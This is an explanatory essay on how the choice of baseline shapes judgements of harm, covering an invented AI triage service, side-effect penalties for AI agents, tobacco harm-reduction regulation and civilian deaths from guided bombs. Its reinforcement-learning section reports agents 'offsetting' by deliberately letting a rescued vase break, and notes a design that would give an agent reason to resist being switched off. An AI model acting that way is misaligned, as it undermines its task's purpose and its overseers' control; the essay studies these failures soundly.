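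However, the region may never fund the alternative. If it turns down the AI because nurses for everyone would miss only 20 emergencies, and then doesn't hire them, it will keep missing 36. Marklund and colleagues raise a related objection to theoretical work on AI agents, which often compares an agent's performance with the best possible. An agent can fall short of the best and still be useful, so the shortfall doesn't show whether the agent has done damage.

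The alternatives should include other ways of using the same system. If the region kept its nurses for the 600 patients who see them now and gave the AI to the other 400, it would miss 24 emergencies. If it also carried out its hiring plan and used the AI for only the remaining 200, it would miss 22, nearly as few as with nurses for everyone. Both options would cost more than replacing the nurses, which is probably why a sales presentation promising savings would leave them out.

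A required standard is a level of performance or conduct that a law, regulator or profession demands. In the example, regulators allow a miss rate of 1.5 per cent. The standard stays the same however bad the current service is, so a service that endangers patients doesn't pass just because the last one was worse. Nobody has to forecast anything to apply it.

But a strict standard may block an improvement. If the region rejects the AI for missing 30 emergencies when the limit is 15, it keeps a service that misses 36. The nurses miss 2 per cent, so they don't meet the standard either, and closing their phone line for the same reason would raise missed emergencies to 60. Regulators often hold new systems to standards that they never enforced on the old ones. There is a similar argument about whether to compare driverless cars with average drivers or careful ones.

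Both versions of Circular A-4 that the GW Regulatory Studies Center compared encourage agencies to consider how well people comply with existing rules. An estimate of what the AI would change should therefore use the nurses' actual miss rate of 2 per cent, not the 1.5 per cent they are supposed to achieve.

### When the system changes its own baseline

All five figures describe the region before it buys the AI, and buying it may change them. If managers then cut the nursing staff until nurses could see only 200 patients a month, and the AI failed, the region would miss 52 emergencies. Nurses could also fall out of practice. If the region kept enough of them for 600 patients but they came to miss 4 per cent, switching off the AI would mean 48 missed emergencies.

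Before the staff cuts, using the AI prevented six missed emergencies a month compared with the existing service. After the cuts, it still misses 30 a month, but that is 22 fewer than if it were switched off. If the vendor released a worse version that missed 50, switching it off would still increase the number of missed emergencies, to 52.

A manager deciding whether to keep the AI would be right to use 52 as the baseline, because the old service no longer exists and rebuilding it would take time. An auditor asking whether the region was right to buy the AI should use the 28 that the region could have expected. If the auditor also uses 52, the harm done by dismantling the old service counts in favour of the AI that replaced it. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, each new treatment became the baseline for the next, which is one reason to keep a record of the original practice.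 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that baselines can drift in the same way when AI developers compare new models with existing ones.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the staff cuts count as an effect of the AI. Richens and colleagues discuss a trial in which untreated patients get extra care. The treatment's total benefit is its advantage over the combination of no treatment and extra care, while its direct benefit leaves out the extra care. The invented AI's direct effect comes from the advice it gives patients, and its total effect also includes how managers react to having it, including the staff cuts. Vendors will usually prefer to report the direct effect because they don't control staffing, but the region does and needs to know the total effect.

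Advice can also change how much people investigate for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who sees AI advice and then decides how much more to find out before acting. It compares the resulting decisions with those the same person would make without the AI. When there are only two possible states, such as emergency and no emergency, the advice never makes decisions worse on average. With three possible states, such as three illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, it can make them worse. The model covers a single decision, so it doesn't show how years of relying on advice would affect a nurse's judgement.

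Marklund and colleagues avoid a sliding baseline by starting theirs at the moment when the agent becomes available. Any later damage to people's ability to manage without it then counts against the agent. They grade the damage on a scale that runs from the baseline down to the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a random heap of blocks in place of a city that players built in the game Minecraft. For a number η between 0 and 1, they call performance *V* "η-catastrophic" if

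$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where $V^{\emptyset}$ is the baseline and $V^{\perp}$ is the value of the unrelated course of events. A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance. On the grid, the lower end of the scale is zero. The agent that merely froze the world would therefore be almost halfway to it, because so much of the baseline is expected progress. Anyone who doubts the forecast should doubt that result too.

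### What "doing nothing" can reward

Choosing a baseline becomes a practical engineering problem when an AI agent acts on it. In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent by giving it a numerical reward. An agent that earns a reward only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path, since breaking it costs the agent nothing. Designers can't list everything they want left alone, so some subtract a penalty for changing the world:

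$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* is the distance between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three choices of *s′* in small grid worlds. The paper's own distance measure was the average reduction in how easily the agent could reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases drew a larger penalty than breaking one.

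The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it raises the agent's penalty even though the agent didn't cause it. With this baseline, agents using the researchers' distance measure learned to take the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

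A system that influences people raises the same difficulty, because people would change without it too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that if the baseline is people's initial state, a news recommender that keeps its readers informed would count as harming them. They describe methods that instead estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without the recommender.

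The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

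The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It penalises each change once, when it happens, so the agent no longer has a reason to undo a rescue. Agents with this baseline behaved well on both belt tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it for that reason and because not acting never incurs a penalty. The tests were very simple, though, and the agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing.

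A later paper by the same lead researcher, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), shows a serious flaw in the stepwise baseline. In one example, an agent has to go to a shop and opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty, and closing the door only delays the reward. The invented region is in the same position after cutting its nurses. If the baseline for its yearly review is the 52 emergencies it would now miss without the AI, the review gives nobody a reason to rebuild the old service.

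Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, replied that this allows both good and bad offsetting. Closing the door undoes a by-product of the task, while returning the vase to the belt undoes the task's purpose. Neither baseline distinguishes between the two. Rewarding the agent for keeping the task complete would protect the vase, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

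Doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes, so under the stepwise baseline the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee over the seats. A safer comparison would be with a car that follows the road, but that makes the baseline a standard of conduct. The designer then has to define good driving, although the penalty was meant to avoid the need to specify some of that behaviour.

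The problem now extends to agents built on language models, which can take irreversible actions through software tools. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), even reading can have a side effect, because looking at some information removes a change that the agent will need and can't recover during the task. A "do nothing" baseline for such an agent therefore has to exclude reading as well.

### Adopting, compensating and blaming

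Much of the disagreement between baselines comes from people asking different questions, so Richens and colleagues let the person asking choose the default.

Deciding whether to adopt a system is a choice between futures, so the relevant baselines are the status quo projected forward and the best alternative that somebody will fund. The hypothetical region should not replace its nurses with the AI if it trusts its hiring plan, because 30 is worse than 28. It has a good case for using the AI alongside them. The no-service baseline applies to this decision only if the patients would otherwise get nothing.

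Compensation concerns what a particular patient lost, so the baseline is what that patient would otherwise have received. For the 600 patients who used to see a nurse, that is the status quo. The AI would miss 18 emergencies among them, and the nurses would have missed 12. If the AI misses all the cases that the nurses would have missed, six patients a month are worse off, and if it misses none of the same cases, all 18 are. The six fewer missed emergencies across the region don't offset these losses, because the benefit goes to other people. Since the region dismissed its nurses, it shouldn't be able to defeat a claim by pointing out that they are gone.

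Blame depends on what someone should have done, so the required standard is the natural baseline. Officials who bought the AI knowing that it missed twice as many emergencies as regulators allowed might deserve blame even if the total missed fell. A nurse who follows every rule and still misses a stroke might deserve none, although her patient is no better off than if she had missed it through carelessness. The standard also has to cover people whom the region never served. Otherwise, officials could be blamed for giving 400 patients an adviser that misses 3 per cent of emergencies, but not for leaving them without one, even though they would miss 6 per cent on their own.

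## Harm per use and total harm

In the invented health region, the same 1,000 patients fell ill each month whichever service the region chose, so a lower miss rate always meant fewer missed emergencies. But some systems also change how often people do something. Guided bombs may have led governments to order more air strikes, and driverless cars may lead people to travel more. Such a system can reduce the harm per use and still increase the total harm.

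If *N* is the number of uses and *h* is the average harm per use, total harm is

$$H = N \times h$$

Suppose people use a machine 100 times a year and each use does 0.5 units of harm on average, for a total of 50. A new model cuts the harm per use to 0.2. If people still use it 100 times, total harm falls to 20. At 250 uses it is back to 50, and at 300 uses it reaches 60.

Total harm rises when use grows by more than the factor by which harm per use fell:

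$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} > \frac{h_0}{h_1}$$

The subscript 0 marks values before the change, and the subscript 1 marks values after it. In the example, harm per use fell by a factor of 2.5, so the break-even point is 250 uses. If harm per use falls by only 10 per cent, a rise in use of just over 11 per cent cancels the gain.

### Uses that replace other means

Critics of a system often stop at this sum, which assumes that none of the 200 extra uses replaced another way of doing the job. Suppose that 100 of them did, and that the other methods would have caused 0.3 units of harm per use. Harm from the system rose by 10 units, but 30 units of harm from the other methods were avoided, so total harm fell by 20 units.

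| Uses of the new model | Number | Harm without it | Harm with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously done on the old model | 100 | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Previously done by other means | 100 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Added | 100 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| All | 300 | 80 | 60 | −20 |

In general, if *R* is the number of extra uses that replaced other means and *r* is the harm each of those would have done, the change in total harm is

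$$\Delta H = N_1h_1 - N_0h_0 - R\,r$$

The answer depends heavily on *R*, which nobody can observe. Harm rose by 10 if all 200 extra uses were added, and fell by 50 if they all replaced other means. The new model reduces harm if more than about 33 of the extra uses, or one in six, replaced something else. This threshold also depends on how harmful the other means were. If they had done only 0.1 units of harm per use, they would have been safer than the new model, and it would have taken 100 replacements to break even.

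### How strongly use responds

Economists describe how strongly use responds with an elasticity, here the percentage by which use grows for each 1 per cent fall in harm per use. If the elasticity ε is constant, then for some constant *k*

$$N = k\,h^{-\varepsilon} \quad\text{and so}\quad H = k\,h^{1-\varepsilon}$$

When ε is greater than 1, the exponent on *h* is negative, and total harm rises as harm per use falls. When ε is exactly 1, total harm stays the same. When ε is between 0 and 1, total harm falls, but by less than it would if use stayed constant. In the example, use tripled after a 2.5-fold fall in harm per use, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, use would have grown to 158 and total harm would have fallen to about 32, compared with 20 if use had stayed constant.

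An elasticity above 1 doesn't prove that a system increased harm overall, because the formula covers only one means and leaves out whatever the extra uses replaced. Use may also grow for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as the new machine being faster or cheaper, and the break-even condition still applies.

### Coal, cars and drugs

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that engines that burned less coal for the same work would lead Britain to burn more coal overall, because cheaper power would help industry expand. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). In the formula, *N* is the work that engines do, *h* is the coal burned per unit of work, and Jevons was claiming an elasticity above 1.

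Later events went against Jevons's forecast that coal would run short. John Maynard Keynes called it "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, and Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* points out that Jevons failed to foresee oil and hydroelectric power. The article still describes his claim that more efficient engines increase coal use as one of the pioneering insights of ecological economics. A rise in coal use alongside better engines would not prove that claim, because industry might have grown anyway. A proper test would estimate how much coal Britain would have burned with the old engines. Jevons also warned, in a passage collected in *Quotes, data and comments*, that a more efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain. That extra cost limits how much cheaper the work becomes.

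In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about car safety. The US government had made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other features compulsory in the 1960s (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman concluded that the regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He found that fewer people inside cars died, but more pedestrians and others outside them did. He attributed this to drivers' "demand for risk", which leads them to drive less carefully in safer cars.

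Drivers who speed because they feel safer make each mile more dangerous than the engineers expected, whether or not they drive more. Peltzman's effect therefore affects *h*, while Jevons's affects *N*. Someone who takes the harm per mile from a crash test and assumes that people will drive as before will overstate the benefit even if traffic doesn't grow.

Most later research found that Peltzman was right about the behaviour and wrong about its size. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some careless driving in response to safer cars, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no such response. *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a substantial response, though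 the estimate was imprecise. Even so, Chirinko and Harper calculated that air bags cut deaths by between 13.8 and 26.1 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter from a 2001 book on tobacco. The chapter concludes that safer cars led to more speeding but fewer deaths overall. Many of these studies used national totals, which are weak evidence of how individual drivers behaved.

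Formula One is an exception. Safety changes there between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to drive faster when racing becomes safer. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, quoted in the National Academies chapter, found no measurable response among ordinary drivers to safety measures they couldn't see, or to measures that mattered only after a crash had begun. Formula One drivers, by contrast, responded more strongly to changes in the chance of dying in an accident. The response probably depends on whether people know that the risk has fallen and gain something by taking more risk. Drinkers, for example, had no new reason to fight when some Scottish pubs switched to glasses that crumbled instead of shattering.

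In drug policy, Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, argued that the US government should aim to minimise total harm, including the harm done by enforcement, and treat lower use as a means to that end. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter later split the number of uses into two parts, in a formula that the National Academies chapter reproduces:

$$\text{Total harm} = \text{harm per use} \times \text{uses per user} \times \text{number of users}$$

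According to the chapter, these quantities affect one another. If a drug becomes less harmful, more people may start using it, fewer may stop, former users may return, and current users may take more.

The evidence on whether a safer product increases use differs from case to case. A National Research Council panel found no credible evidence that giving drug users clean needles led them to inject more, and the needles reduced an important risk factor for HIV. Heroin addicts on methadone, a substitute opiate, die at a much lower rate than untreated addicts. Researchers have found no sign that methadone draws in new users, although their tests for this are weak. But filter and low-tar cigarettes led more people to smoke, and smokers on average smoked more of them. Because a safer product may or may not increase use, researchers have to measure its effect on use in each case.

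Average harm per use can also change when no individual use becomes safer or more dangerous. Caulkins and Reuter describe a period when surveys found far fewer Americans using cocaine while hospital emergency rooms recorded many more cocaine cases. In 1991, fewer than 4 per cent of the past year's users said they had sought emergency care for their drug use. Large numbers of light users could therefore stop without much effect on hospitals, while a smaller group of heavy users got worse. A change in the mix of uses can also make a new AI system look safer. If 100 dangerous uses at 0.5 units of harm each continue and people add 400 minor uses at 0.05 units each, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.14 although nobody is safer, and total harm rises from 50 to 70.

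Caulkins and Reuter also doubt that anyone can add up the harms of drugs, because burglaries and battered children have no common unit. The formula works best for one kind of harm at a time, such as deaths.

### The test in American tobacco law

The U.S. Code requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh these effects before a new tobacco product goes on sale. The FDA must consider the "risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including users and nonusers". It must take into account whether the product makes existing tobacco users more or less likely to stop and other people more or less likely to start.

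A company that wants to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful faces a stricter test. It must show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users and benefit the health of the whole population. The FDA must also consider smokers who would have quit but switch to the new product instead. Even a much safer product adds harm for these smokers, because their counterfactual is no tobacco.

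As an invented example, suppose that nicotine pouches, which people hold between the gum and the lip, do a twentieth of the harm of smoking. If 100 smokers switch and 30 of them would otherwise have quit, switching reduces harm by 66.5 smokers' worth among the 70 who would have kept smoking and adds 1.5 among the other 30. The net reduction is 65, so 1,300 people who had never used nicotine could take up pouches before the added harm cancelled it out. If one in ten of these new users switched to cigarettes, the limit would drop to about 450.

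Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, model this dispute and find that either side can be right, depending on how enjoyable and addictive the safer product is and how well it substitutes for the original.

On 30 June 2026, the FDA (2026) allowed the company that makes ZYN, the most popular American brand of nicotine pouch, to advertise 20 of its products as carrying a lower risk of six diseases than cigarettes. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) describes a company survey of 1,266 ZYN users, in which 42 per cent recalled smoking in the weeks before they started on the pouches and 15.1 per cent still smoked when they answered, typically five or six months later. Some of those who stopped would presumably have quit anyway. The review also describes a 10-week study in which 24 per cent of ZYN users gave up all other tobacco, but 49 per cent of the ZYN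 group dropped out and the company reported switching only for those who finished.

However, the share of high-school students using nicotine pouches rose from 1.4 per cent in 2022 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. In a 2022 survey, 41.4 per cent of adults who used pouches had never smoked, although some may have used other tobacco. The FDA concluded that the benefit to adults who switch outweighed the risk to young people and other non-users. Its permission lasts five years, but the agency can withdraw it earlier if many more young people take up the pouches. Colliver reports in *FDA Clears Zyn* (2026) that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, fear the claim will help attract a new generation of users.

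The baseline for this decision is the same products sold without the claim, because the FDA had already authorised their sale in January 2025. The new order changed only what the company could say about them. The switching studies did not include the claim, so they can't show what it adds. In the experiment that tested the claim, seeing it did not affect whether smokers or non-smokers intended to use ZYN. The FDA's reviewer suggested that the study may have understated the effect because many participants already used pouches, and that repeated advertising could persuade people who both smoke and use pouches to switch fully. That is plausible, but the effect of repeated advertising is still a forecast.

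The same law can block a product that is probably safer than cigarettes. The FDA refused to authorise certain flavoured e-cigarettes because it judged that flavours lead young people to start, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*.

### When added uses bring benefits

Total harm can be the wrong measure if people gain something from the added uses. Driving faster saves time, and a medicine that reaches twice as many patients may cause more side effects in total and still be worth having. Caulkins and Reuter ask whether the pleasure of taking drugs should be weighed against the harm. Someone who counted the pleasure might see the fall in casual drug use after 1980 as a failure, though Caulkins and Reuter think most people would not count it.

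An analysis that counts benefits has to use the same baseline for them as for harm. A smoker who uses a nicotine pouch instead of a cigarette would have gotten nicotine anyway, so the gain is mostly the harm avoided. In the worked example, the 100 uses previously done on the old model and the 100 done by other means would have brought roughly the same benefits without the new model, so only the 100 added uses bring substantially new benefits.

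When users bear all the harm themselves, their choices indicate how much they value the benefit. People who turned down the old machine at 0.5 units of harm per use and accept the new one at 0.2 presumably value a use at between 0.2 and 0.5 units. They are better off, and so are the existing users, even if total harm rises. This reasoning assumes that users understand the risk and can choose freely, which is doubtful for an addictive product. It fails when the harm falls on someone else, such as a pedestrian or a family living near a military target. The evaluator then has to estimate the benefits separately and say who receives them. Listing harms and benefits before subtracting one from the other makes it harder to hide a group that is harmed and gets no benefit.

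Even a favourable total may include uses that do more harm than good. Suppose that all 200 extra uses of the machine are added ones, that others bear the harm, and that each extra use brings a benefit worth 0.1 units. The benefits come to 20 and total harm rises by 10, so the new model seems worthwhile, with a net gain of 10. But each extra use does 0.2 units of harm for a benefit of 0.1. If people had adopted the new model and kept to the original 100 uses, harm would have fallen by 30 units, three times that net gain. A seller who argues that the benefits of wider use outweigh the harm should therefore also compare the system with the same system under tighter limits on its use.

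## Did guided weapons cause less civilian harm per strike?

In October 1999, four months after NATO stopped bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, US defence secretary Cohen and the country's top general, Shelton, told the Senate in their *Kosovo After-Action Review* that it was "the most precise and lowest-collateral-damage air campaign in history". But three years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians* reported that both the share of guided bombs and the number of civilians killed per bomb had risen from the 1991 Gulf War to Yugoslavia and again to Afghanistan.

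Both accounts could be right, because deaths per bomb can rise while deaths per target fall.

### From thousands of bombs to one

Half of the bombs that American B-17s dropped in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aim point. By Vietnam that distance, the circular error probable, was 400 feet, and by 1991 it was 10 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Casualties* (2003). The 10-foot figure is for guided bombs, but most of the bombs dropped on Iraq were unguided.

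The number of bombs needed to hit something falls much faster than the miss distance. If bombs scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands within a distance *r* of it is

$$p = 1 - 2^{-(r/R)^2}$$

where *R* is the circular error probable. For a small target, halving *R* makes a hit about four times as likely. A building that covers 6,000 square feet is roughly equivalent to a circle with a radius of 44 feet. The formula gives a B-17's bomb about one chance in 8,200 of hitting it, a Vietnam-era bomb one chance in 120, and a bomb with a 10-foot error near certainty.

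Published estimates are close to these. Bloomgarden and Conetta, two American defence analysts, estimate that a target of that size required 9,000 bombs in the Second World War, 176 in Vietnam, and either 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb in 1991. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal* gives a lower Second World War average of 648 bombs for each target destroyed, perhaps because many targets were larger than one building. By either estimate, most of the bombs in a 1944 raid missed the target, and they often hit people's homes.

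Combat results were worse than the formula suggests. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, found in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets with 41 to 60 per cent of their bombs in the 1991 campaign, not the 80 per cent that the Pentagon and the manufacturer had reported. The coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. In Kosovo, Canadian pilots missed with about 100 of their 361 laser-guided bombs, and about 65 per cent of British ones were confirmed hits.

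The Air Force's supporters rejected the auditors' complaint. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* put the 1991 average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, and noted that planners often sent a second bomb in case the first failed. The auditors' eleven tons is far more than 2.2 bombs weigh, so the two sides were presumably counting targets differently. One might count a whole airfield or factory, and the other a single aim point within it. But even if half the bombs missed, the number needed would only double, which is a small increase compared with the fall from 9,000 or even 176 bombs per target.

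### How many of the bombs were guided

Published figures for the share of munitions that were guided in the 1991 Gulf War range from 3 to 10 per cent. The table *Air-Delivered Munitions in Desert Storm*, which reproduces figures from the official Gulf War Air Power Survey, lists 9,342 guided bombs and 210,004 unguided ones. Guided bombs were about 4 per cent of all bombs, close to the lowest published figure. Adding cruise missiles, anti-radar missiles and other guided missiles brings the guided total to about 17,600 of some 227,600 weapons, or 8 per cent. The often-quoted 10 per cent is probably that share rounded up. The table leaves out missiles fired by Army helicopters.

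Published figures for the share of munitions in Kosovo that were guided differ by a factor of three. Fenrick (2001), in *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*, cites 23,614 bombs and missiles, 35 per cent of them guided. Other sources give 29 or 30 per cent. The Monitor's 2003 article gives 98 per cent, but for the munitions that American planes dropped on Serbian forces.

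The Los Angeles Times article *NATO Getting Back to Basics in Air War* (1999) explains most of the gap. Until early May, some Pentagon officials boasted that nearly all the munitions were guided. Then Yugoslav air defences weakened, and NATO sent B-52s, B-1s and other bombers to drop unguided ones. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the campaign on the ground, also cites cost and dwindling stocks of guided weapons. The 98 per cent is almost certainly an early American figure that later writers applied to the whole campaign, in which about a third of the munitions were guided.

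In Afghanistan in 2001, 60 to 70 per cent of the weapons used were guided. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, put the share in the 2003 invasion of Iraq at 68 per cent of 29,199 weapons, including 802 Tomahawk cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines.

### Deaths per bomb, per ton and per target

With the shares settled, it is possible to check the newspaper's claim about deaths per bomb.

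| Campaign | Weapons used | Guided share | Civilians killed from the air | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | about 227,600 | 8% | 1,000 to 3,000 | 4 to 13 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 23,614 | 35% | 488 to 527 | 21 to 22 |
| Afghanistan, October 2001 to March 2002 | about 26,000 | 60 to 70% | 1,000 to 1,300 | 38 to 50 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 29,199 | 68% | no separate count for air attacks | unknown |

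The total for Afghanistan comes from Human Rights Watch's *Fatally Flawed* (2002), a report on cluster bombs, and covers American bombs only. The death count runs only to January 2002, so the true rate is higher than the table shows. The Monitor cited an estimate that the Afghan rate was four times the Yugoslav one, which would fit roughly 12,000 to 15,000 bombs by January. That is plausible, since Conetta's *Operation Enduring Freedom* (2002) examined why more civilians had died in Afghanistan than in Yugoslavia although fewer bombs had fallen.

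The rising trend depends on which death counts one accepts. For 1991, Human Rights Watch estimated 2,500 to 3,000 civilian deaths and an analysis in Foreign Policy estimated 1,000, but Greenpeace put the toll as high as 15,000. The Greenpeace figure would mean 66 deaths per 1,000 weapons, more than the table shows for Afghanistan. For Afghanistan, the economist Marc Herold counted 4,050 deaths from press reports, three to four times the table's estimate. There is no usable figure for Iraq in 2003. *Disappearing the Dead*, from the Project on Defense Alternatives, estimates that the Afghan and Iraq wars killed perhaps 6,000 non-combatants in total by February 2004, but this includes people killed by ground forces.

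Even if the rise was real, it need not mean that guided bombs were more dangerous to civilians. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a bridge near some houses. It needs either 100 unguided bombs, which kill ten people in total, or two guided bombs, which kill one. With guided bombs, deaths per bomb rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while deaths per bridge fall from ten to one. The unguided raid has fewer deaths per bomb because 98 or 99 of its bombs miss the bridge, and most of those land in the river or in fields without killing anyone.

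Deaths per bomb also depended on where the bombs fell. In 1991 Iraq had a large conventional army, and much of the bombing hit troops and equipment in open desert. Afghanistan had few fixed military targets, and pilots struggled to tell fighters from civilians. In the Kosovo campaign, heavy bombers dropped large numbers of unguided bombs on western and southern Kosovo at the end of May 1999. People had largely left the area, and Human Rights Watch found that the heavier bombing there did not increase civilian deaths. Those bombs lowered the campaign's deaths per bomb, but they would have killed a great many people if dropped on Belgrade.

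Counting bombs also treats very different weapons as equal. A cluster bomb counts as one bomb, although those dropped on Afghanistan held about 200 bomblets each. In Iraq in 2003, 99 per cent of the 2,000-pound bombs were guided but only 56 per cent of the 500-pound ones. The Project on Defense Alternatives estimates that a 2,000-pound bomb kills or wrecks nearly everything within 35 metres, compared with 20 metres for a 500-pound bomb. So guided bombs were heavier on average, which would raise deaths per bomb even if they landed more accurately.

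Counting deaths per ton of bombs adjusts for the weight dropped. Fenrick, a legal adviser to the prosecutors at the UN's Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, used this measure to compare Kosovo with earlier campaigns. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 50 people per ton, the July 1943 raids on Hamburg about eight, and the bombing of Dresden 3.5. Kosovo's rate was 0.08, but Linebacker II, the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, had the same rate at the very start of the era of guided weapons. The journalist Fred Kaplan compared Kosovo with Rolling Thunder, an earlier campaign over Vietnam, and also found no improvement per ton.

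Fenrick's figure for deaths per ton in Kosovo may be too high. It is based on a total weight of 6,303 tons for 23,614 weapons, or about a quarter of a ton each, which seems light given that many of the guided bombs weighed a ton. If the true total weight was twice as high, the rate would be halved. Even so, most of the fall in deaths per ton since 1945 had already happened by 1972. By then American commanders were no longer trying to burn down cities, and that change did more to lower the rate than guidance did.

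Guided weapons compare better on deaths per target than on deaths per ton. If Kosovo and Linebacker II killed equally many people per ton, and hitting a building takes far fewer tons of guided bombs, then each building hit with guided bombs probably involved fewer deaths. This is an inference, since nobody recorded deaths per target in either campaign. It also doesn't show that guided bombs did better than unguided ones in the same war. Human Rights Watch could identify the weapon in only 28 of the 90 Kosovo incidents in which civilians died. Guided weapons caused 21 of those and cluster bombs seven. Guided weapons made up only a third of all the weapons used, but their larger share of the identified incidents doesn't necessarily show that they were worse. NATO used only guided weapons in Belgrade, where a mistake was more likely to kill someone, and the investigators could most easily confirm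 guided weapons at bridges and in the capital.

The right unit depends on the baseline. If an air force was going to destroy a bridge anyway, civilian deaths per bridge destroyed is the fair measure. If nobody would have ordered a raid with 100 unguided bombs so close to houses, the guided strike is an additional attack and doesn't spare anyone a less accurate one. This distinction doesn't show whether such additional strikes became common.

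### Emergency strikes, planned strikes and drones

Comparisons per strike can also mislead when the strikes had different purposes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Airpower Kills Civilians* (2009), air attacks in Afghanistan killed 116 civilians in 2006, when US and NATO aircraft dropped 1,770 bombs, and 321 in 2007, when they dropped 3,572. That is 66 and 90 deaths per 1,000 bombs, three to four times the Kosovo rate. Yet planned attacks on Taliban targets killed civilians in only one known case each year. The rest of the deaths came almost entirely from emergency strikes, when troops under fire called for help. Crews might have watched a house for days before a planned strike, but in an emergency they had minutes, and the troops below often didn't know who else was nearby.

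*Chasing Success* (Sewall 2016) describes an Air Force study from the same period, in which analysts matched 25 incidents that Human Rights Watch had documented with 64 American air strikes. Attacks on buildings were much more likely to kill or injure civilians, presumably because crews can't see through roofs. The sample was small and left out special operations forces. The study also found that civilian casualties rose with ground operations, as one would expect if most casualties came from emergency strikes.

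Claims about drones have this problem. In 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf argued in Foreign Policy that drone strikes killed 35 times as many civilians as attacks by manned aircraft. The drone strikes they counted were in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States mostly targeted individual militants in houses and cars. The manned strikes were in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, where aircraft also bombed trenches, weapons stores and fighters in open country. Manned aircraft would also have had a poor record if they had been sent to kill individual militants in family compounds.

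Drones also did worse in a narrower comparison. Larry Lewis, a researcher who advised the US military, found in classified data that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely as manned strikes to cause civilian casualties. Limiting the comparison to one country and one year removes many of the differences between them, though drones and jets may still have had different missions. Neither study can show whether guidance saves lives, because both kinds of aircraft fired guided weapons. A fair test of the drone itself would compare drone and manned strikes on the same kinds of target, with the same time to prepare and the same people counting the dead.

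### Who counted the dead

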